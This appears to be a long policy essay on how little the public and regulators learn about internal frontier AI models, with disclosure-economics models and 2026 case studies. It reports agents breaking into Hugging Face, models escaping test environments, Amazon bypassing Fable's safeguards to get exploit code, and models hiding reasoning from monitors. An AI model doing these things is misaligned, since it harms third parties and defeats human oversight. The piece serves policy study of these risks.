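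Europe has a similar weakness. The Code requires a detailed Model Report when a developer places a model on the market, but Kwon and Casper think that for a purely internal model officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Until a regulator or court decides, companies have a reason to prefer the reading that requires less.

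Most people will not see even the summaries. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot request them. Officials in both states may pass reports to other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials in those states but not voters.

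Companies have good reasons to want some secrecy. A report explaining how a model gained a new ability could help a rival copy it, and one describing an unfixed security flaw could help a criminal. Kwon and Casper accept this but point out that nuclear, drug and bank regulators also handle trade secrets and still see far more than summaries. They suggest that developers give the government the underlying test data in confidence and keep a log of changes that inspectors can examine.

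An outside audit can also check a company's account without making it public. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required independent assessments, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law. CSIS compared the enacted state laws and found that only Illinois's requires them. The comparison suggests this is because the strictest state bills have failed, and the ones that passed mostly require what the large companies already do.

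AEI sees an advantage in the lighter approach, because a duty to disclose can keep up with technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a fair point about what a law should require of companies, but it is less convincing for internal models, because most of the disclosure about them is confidential and in summary form.

Penalties may not add much pressure. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, so $3 million was roughly 15 minutes' worth. The risk of bad publicity probably matters more to them. New York intends to enforce the law, and its attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

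### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed private

These deadlines can be compared with the dates of the agent incidents of summer 2026. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's part from a talk the company gave at a security conference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) covers the disclosures by Anthropic and Hugging Face, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds an earlier episode.

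| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped agents that had taken over one of its internal software services | 4 July | 5 August | 32 days after the company acted |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 20 or 21 July | About a week after the break-in ended |
| Claude models reached outside companies' systems during tests | From April | 30 July | At least three months after the first case |
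| OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face | From May | Mid-September | About four months |

Only the first row clearly measures how long a company knew about a problem before it told the public. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, so it apparently did not know about them for most of those three months. OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been used in the attack. A reporting deadline cannot help when the company has not noticed the incident.

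Some of the ignorance was avoidable. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report showed that, weeks before the breach, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

If the 4 July episode had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 19 July, six days after the agents finished their attack. New York's 72-hour deadline, had the law been in force, would have fallen on 7 July, two days before the attack began. An official in New York would have received a warning before the attack but would have had only two days to understand it. The report would also have been confidential, so Hugging Face might have learned nothing. OpenAI had already fixed and reported the software flaw by 7 July, which may have seemed sufficient.

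It is doubtful that either state would have required a report. New York's list of critical incidents includes death or injury resulting from loss of control or stolen model weights, and harm on a catastrophic scale. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. California's list also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether the agents' conduct met that test. The EU's Code is broader here, since serious cybersecurity breaches count even when the model is never released. If OpenAI did send California a report, the public would not know, because the state keeps those reports confidential too.

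The breach also qualifies Kwon and Casper's claim that internal models send no signals to the outside world. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI explained its role. But a small firm might never have noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was an unusual victim, an AI company that used AI to defend its systems.

After the disclosures, officials had to ask for most of what they wanted. A House subcommittee requested a briefing, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and senators sent questions by letter. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, and METR said its brief review was not a full investigation of the causes. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They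 want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, much as plane crash investigators can.

The sponsors of the three state laws called the incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In Congress, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by accredited firms, and another bill would let federal authorities halt a model, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's office website. In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill that people close to the talks considered the only realistic chance of a federal safety law before the November elections, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. No federal safety law passed before the elections.

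## Why a company's silence tells outsiders little

The law requires companies to disclose very little about their internal models, so most outsiders know only what the companies choose to tell them. If a company doesn't mention a new model, a senator or journalist could conclude that it has none, or that it is hiding one. Economists have studied for decades how people should interpret such silence, mostly using sellers of goods and shares as examples.

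### From used cars to full disclosure

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden information can ruin a market for used cars. Suppose each car is worth between nothing and $10,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car should sell, but buyers cannot tell a good one from a bad one. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $6,000. The same problem arises at every other price, so the market collapses.

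The car owners in Akerlof's model cannot prove that a good car is good. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, analysed sellers who can. Suppose a mechanic certifies a car's value for free and nobody can fake the certificate. The owner of the best car gets one, because buyers would otherwise pay only the average price. That lowers the average value of the cars without certificates, so the owners of the next-best cars get them too, and so on. Only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain, so buyers should assume that a car without a certificate is among the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. Dye (1986) noted in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that most theories of disclosure reached the same result for firms that can make credible announcements.

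Unlike a car seller, who wants buyers to think highly of the car, an AI company that fears regulation would like officials to think its models are weaker than they are. Suppose officials know that the company has a new internal model, and that its capability v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The company can prove v at no cost. If officials responded to silence by guessing the average, 1/2, every company with a model below 1/2 would prove it. The silent companies would then average 3/4, so those below 3/4 would prove it too, then those below 7/8. Eventually, only a company with the strongest possible model would stay silent, and officials would infer from its silence that v is 1.

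### When disclosure is expensive

One reason companies keep quiet is that disclosure can hurt them. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary disclosure*, modelled managers who incur a cost when they reveal what they know, for example because competitors learn it too. These managers want their firm to look valuable, so they publish news that is better than some threshold and withhold the rest. As Richarson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a higher cost raises that threshold, so managers reveal less.

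The same reasoning works in reverse for the company that wants to look weak. Let c be the cost of disclosure, measured so that paying 0.1 is as bad for the company as having officials think its model 0.1 stronger. A company that reveals v suffers v + c in total. If every company with a model above some threshold t stays silent, officials estimate the average of the silent ones, (1 + t)/2. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so

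t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c

With a cost of 0.1, companies reveal models below 0.8 and hide the rest. Officials who hear nothing estimate 0.9, which is the average of the hidden models. Cost alone therefore hides the details of individual models without biasing officials' estimates on average. As the cost grows, officials learn less from silence. At a cost of 0.5, no company reveals anything, and officials keep their original estimate of 1/2.

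Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later result that managers withhold more when their information is less precise. This matters for AI because some of the most important facts about a company, such as how much its models speed up research, are hard even for its own staff to measure.

### When outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose

Managers also withhold facts that would not help a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why they withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change the share price but not the earnings themselves. In his explanation, investors do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so they cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

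Internal models fit this explanation well, as an invented example shows. Let v be the capability of a company's next model, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 3/4 chance that the model already exists, in which case the company uses it and knows v. Otherwise the company has not finished training it, so nobody knows v and the best guess is 1/2. A company that has the model can easily prove v, but a company that doesn't have it cannot prove that. Either way, the company wants officials' estimate of v to be as low as possible.

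Call the estimate that officials make after silence t. A company with a finished model reveals v if v is below t, because the truth then makes it look weaker than silence would. It stays quiet if v is above t. Officials who hear nothing must therefore weigh two possibilities. There is no finished model, which has probability 1/4 and an average v of 1/2, or the company is hiding one above t, which has probability (3/4)(1 − t) and an average v of (1 + t)/2. Their estimate is the weighted average:

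t = [(1/4)(1/2) + (3/4)(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [1/4 + (3/4)(1 − t)]

Multiplying out gives

3t² − 8t + 4 = 0

The solutions are 2/3 and 2, and only 2/3 lies between 0 and 1. So the company reveals its model if v is below 2/3 and hides it otherwise. The values of v for hidden models are spread evenly between 2/3 and 1, so they average 5/6, but officials who hear nothing estimate v to be 2/3.

The officials reason correctly. The company is silent half the time, and in half of those cases it is hiding a finished model. Their estimate of 2/3 is the average of 1/2 (no finished model) and 5/6 (a hidden one). But it is too high whenever the model is unfinished and too low whenever the company is hiding one, so a regulator underestimates AI in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

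An official who infers nothing from silence does worse. That official keeps estimating 1/2, so the company hides every model above 1/2. Those models average 3/4, so the official underestimates them by 1/4 on average instead of 1/6.

How much the company can hide depends on how sure officials are that the model exists. If it exists with probability q, the equation becomes qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, so t = 1/(1 + √(1 − q)).

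| Chance that the model exists | Company reveals models below | Average hidden model | Officials' underestimate of hidden models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Officials can therefore improve their estimate by finding out that a model exists, even if they learn nothing about what it can do. New York's new register would help less with this than it could, because it lists companies rather than their models.

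The numbers depend on what officials want to know. If they care only about what the company has today, and count an unfinished model as zero, the threshold in the 75% case drops to 0.45. Hidden models then average 0.73, and officials underestimate them by more than a quarter of the scale. A disclosure cost also lowers the threshold. In the original version of the example, a cost of 0.1 lowers it from 0.67 to 0.56.

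### When investors are listening too

A public announcement reaches investors as well as officials, and investors usually reward a company for having a strong model. If the company cares more about investors, it wants everyone's estimate to be high, and the result in the 75% case is reversed. The company reveals models above 1/3 and hides weaker ones, which average 1/6. Outsiders who hear nothing estimate 1/3, so they now overestimate the hidden models.

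An official may not know whether a company cares more about regulators or investors. If the two seem equally likely, the official's estimate after hearing nothing is 1/2, the same as before, because a company worried about regulators hides models above 1/2 and a company courting investors hides models below 1/2.

A company can try to keep what it tells investors from reaching officials by briefing investors in private. This is harder when it sells shares to the public, because it has to publish a prospectus that officials can also read. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. A prospectus also has to warn investors about risks, so the statement was not simply a boast. But wanting to raise money can lead a company to disclose facts that a regulator would otherwise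 have to ask for.

### Anthropic's August report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring description of its progress. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, discussed the threshold that the prospectus later mentioned. The threshold comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

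Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the safeguards that Anthropic plans to complete by the time the threshold is crossed, including ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers and complete logs of all critical AI development. He doubts that the company is close to finishing them. The report describes the doubling as a potential early warning of the danger that most worries Anthropic, a far greater acceleration that feeds on itself.

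The public version said that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research. The private version, which METR read, put the factor at just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "less than two" was less informative than "roughly two" would have been.

In its review, METR judged that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but a reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5.

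By Milgrom's reasoning, if a company that wants to look slow says only that a number is below two, the reader should suspect that it is close to two, because a company with a figure of 1.3 would have had good reason to say so. Someone who had read the August report this way would have come close to METR's 1.97. But this reading assumes that Anthropic had a precise number and a motive to blur it. The company was unsure of the number, and its report may have said "not yet" because the test in the policy is whether the threshold has been crossed. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic chose the wording to reassure people.

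METR's later estimate for October, about twice the old pace, doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold in July. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace. Cotra still takes the policy and METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold.

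### What a redaction tells the reader

Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from the assessment that METR published with its review in November. METR quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

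If rivals learned how to speed up their research, Anthropic would lose some of its advantage, which is the kind of cost Verrecchia studied. The public might also face more danger, so a regulator who cared nothing for Anthropic's profits could still agree with a redaction.

Readers learn more from a marked redaction than from silence. METR was free to say where Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers at least know that the evidence exists. Dye's explanation no longer applies, because readers can't mistake the company for one with nothing to disclose. The motive remains unclear. A description of which research tasks AI now does well would help a competitor and alarm an official, so a company worried about either would redact the same page. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgment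 "much more than would be ideal."

METR had found a related problem in Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. That report relied partly on a small survey of staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

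METR was persuaded partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. This was also an inference from silence, but a much safer one than an inference about an internal model, because customers had been using Opus 4.6 since its release and any of them could have reported such a result. Nearly everyone who could report the same about an internal model works for the company.

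### Where the theory fits badly

Anthropic has published much that a company trying only to look harmless would have withheld. In its August report, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also revealed a lapse of about eleven months in the company's safeguards against biological weapons, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and he urged AI companies to slow down.

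The report also disclosed a model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This disclosure is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Anthropic described Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and it scored 1.5 points higher on the company's capability index. In the worked example, a company would reveal a model like that because outsiders might otherwise imagine something stronger. But Model 2's advantage was larger on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, where it solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic published that result too, which is harder to explain as an attempt to look weak.

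Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had voluntarily revealed so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Outsiders cannot check whether that is true. A company that discloses moderately bad news may be candid, or it may be withholding only the news above the threshold, as in the worked example. Regular reports make withholding less attractive, because a later report or an outside reviewer may expose the omission.

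Staff can also speak up when their employer would prefer silence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists the letter's claims, including that the companies were close to fully automating that research. The letter did not leak any company's figures, but it gave officials who read it good reason to ask questions.

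Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the more likely investors are to find out that a firm has information, the less the firm withholds, even if they can't find out what the information is. In the worked example, suppose there is an even chance that staff will reveal the existence of any model the company hides, and that the company must decide before it knows whether they will. The threshold then rises from 0.67 to 0.74, so the company hides about a quarter of its finished models instead of a third. If staff reveal that a hidden model exists, officials raise their estimate to 0.87, the true average of the hidden models. If there is no leak, officials estimate 0.60, which is lower than before because the absence of a leak is now evidence that there is no model.

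But people don't always believe such warnings. Mowshowitz points out that insiders had long said publicly that progress was speeding up, and that the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The assessment still surprised many informed people, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The theories above assume that a company can prove what it announces. When it can't, outsiders may discount an honest warning as heavily as a sales pitch, so that speaking up achieves little more than silence.

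*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that public information can lead firms to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that they have less reason to disclose when the public already knows a lot from other sources. A rival's announcement might have this effect on an AI company in two ways. It makes officials think it more likely that the company has a similar model, which raises the threshold as in the table, and it makes the company's own secret less valuable if the rival has already published the method. But the announcement could also make the company more anxious to protect whatever lead it has left.

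OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to a disclosure by Anthropic, but in a way these theories leave out. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched its test records after the attack, so it had not been hiding them from officials. Dye's theory assumes that a company either has information or lacks it, without explaining why. But an AI company partly decides what it will know by choosing how closely to monitor its models and how hard to test them, and a company that would rather not report bad news has less reason to look for it.

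## Claims about models that outsiders cannot test

A company that keeps quiet about an unreleased model can lead outsiders to underestimate it. If the company announces the model, people who cannot try it may overestimate what it can do, or assume that the product they later buy will be the one the company described.

### When the product differed from the preview

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and in April 2025 it released a model under the same name. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the preview on ARC-AGI, its set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released model was a different, smaller one, tuned for use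 in products.

Mathematics scores also fell. OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, which built the test, measured the released o3 at about 10%. TechCrunch pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The December results were real, but for four months people based their arguments about o3 on a model and a computing budget that no customer would get.

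Meta's Llama 4 caused similar confusion in April 2025. Meta announced that its Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The announcement disclosed that the entry was an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, and LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, part of its lead is due to luck.

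Outsiders discovered both discrepancies because they eventually got a product to test. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, so most people could never test it.

### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The company said it did not plan a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to repair their own systems first. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It later extended the offer to another 150 companies in 15 countries, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

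Government agencies got access at very different times.

| Agency | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Using it by 21 April |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Among the early testers |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A briefing in April, full access in June |
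| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | An offer around 1 June, testing Mythos 5 in September |

The American entries for April come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA had the model even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, which advises banks and power plants on defending against cyberattacks, did not have the model, so for about two months it had to rely on what Anthropic told it. Even after CISA got access, the White House had not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

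ENISA waited longest for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported Anthropic's offer of Mythos on 1 June. A month later, the European Commission said an American export ban had so far kept the offer from leading to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By contrast, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 already existed, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which safeguards were active on ENISA's copy, so even a published result would have been hard to interpret.

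### Anthropic's evidence and its critics

Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked models to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. The previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. That search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

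Readers could check very little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing them would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string. If Anthropic later publishes a report that matches one of the hashes, readers will know that it had that exact report in April. The match won't show how serious the flaw is or how much help the model had in finding it.

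Some experts accepted Anthropic's case at once, including Willison (2026), who published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on launch day. Others thought Anthropic was advertising. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details.

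One sceptic, Daniel Stenberg, had scan results for his own project. He leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how he signed a contract to use Mythos but never got access. Someone with access scanned curl for him instead. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws, but after several hours of checking, his team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing".

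But new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl. Other AI tools had already led to two to three hundred fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone before Mythos searched the code. Stenberg acknowledged this and said the model might do better elsewhere. His experience is good evidence against the idea that Mythos can break anything, but weaker evidence about how it compares with its rivals.

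*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing service. Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its showcase flaws. All eight models spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one worked out the full reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort argued that much of the skill lay in the system around the model, such as the software that chooses where to look and checks the answers.

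The small models had a much easier job, though, because Fort had already found the right piece of code. After a reader challenged him, he also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three never did. If a scanner wrongly flagged half the safe code in a program with 10,000 functions, its users would have about 5,000 false alarms to check. Fort says his tests do not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

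### How the numbers changed under outside review

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

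Ratings from the people who maintain the software were lower still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months after the launch. Among flaws with ratings from both, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. At launch, Anthropic's contractors had given exactly the same rating as Claude on 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, and maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. Still, Claude's ratings looked less accurate when the reviewers were less dependent on Anthropic.

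Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were genuine, because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). The withdrawals don't contradict the claim, because they make up about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which is what a 91% success rate would produce. A stronger objection is that most of the findings were still unresolved, and about 23,000 others had not reached the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 fixes, compared with the ledger's 202. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the ledger by then listed 217 fixes and 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

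Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, so the small number of fixes does not mean there were few flaws. Mozilla, which pays staff to work on Firefox, got much further with repairs. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that one release fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in effort, so Mythos was not necessarily twelve times better at finding flaws. But the flaws were probably real, because Mozilla spent its own engineers' time fixing them.

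### What independent testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most informative public tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

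The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test gave no evidence that Mythos could break into a major bank, though a newspaper reader in April could easily have concluded that it could.

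In a later round, Mythos completed the company network in six of ten attempts and a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between the two models on that network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier trend. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but also means that another company's model was close behind.

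Part of the disagreement arose because two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name. According to Epoch AI, one was an early internal checkpoint and the other was a much stronger version from April, which the Glasswing partners received. Some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. People who saw no advantage over GPT-5.5 were often describing that checkpoint, not the version that impressed AISI.

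Many people concluded more from the launch of Mythos than the evidence supports. The model was considerably better than Anthropic's previous one, especially at turning flaws into attacks, and it found real flaws that people had missed for decades. But other tools could already do much of the defensive work. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) notes that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. A company that postponed security work until it could get Mythos would have overestimated how much it needed that model.

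### The release and withdrawal of Fable

Anthropic gave the public part of an answer on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to paying customers and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Outside benchmarks supported the company's claims about the model's general ability. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and on tests of coding, office work and scientific research.

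Customers still could not check the claims about hacking, because Fable's safeguards blocked most of that work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for dangerous requests, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless ones too. A security engineer who found Fable unhelpful would therefore have learned very little about the underlying model.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which knew more about the models than anyone else, complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

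The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time.

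If Anthropic's account is right, officials treated an ordinary ability as a sign of an extraordinary one. The company badly wanted its product back, but the comparison used models already on sale, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. This kind of check is useful whenever a hidden or restricted model appears to do something alarming, because it shows whether the ability is new before anyone decides how to respond.

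The mistake, if it was one, left customers without access for 19 days. It also delayed European officials who had no part in the decision. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU had been waiting for a view of threats to its own infrastructure, and that the United States could end its chance of getting one overnight. Access has since widened a little. In October, Anthropic opened a programme that lets security professionals apply to use its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks.

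### Proofs from a model that nobody outside could use

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an unreleased model's work without access to the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs written in code that a computer can check.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already verified. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI to know that a proof written by a secret model is correct. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but that is usually far less work than following the whole argument.

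People had to check the remaining papers, as is usual in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported. Readers can find such mistakes quickly because the papers contain the whole argument, whereas a flaw in a secret benchmark might go unnoticed for months.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how often the model fails. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or advanced 372 of them, or about 9%. That is a remarkable result for research problems, but someone who saw only the successes might think the model could solve nearly anything. The proofs are public, but outsiders must take the company's word for how many attempts were made and how much computing was used.

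Anthropic could not have opened its evidence for Mythos to everyone in the same way while most of the flaws remained unfixed.

### Anonymous staff on unreleased models

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models "far more powerful" than the public ones and said the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

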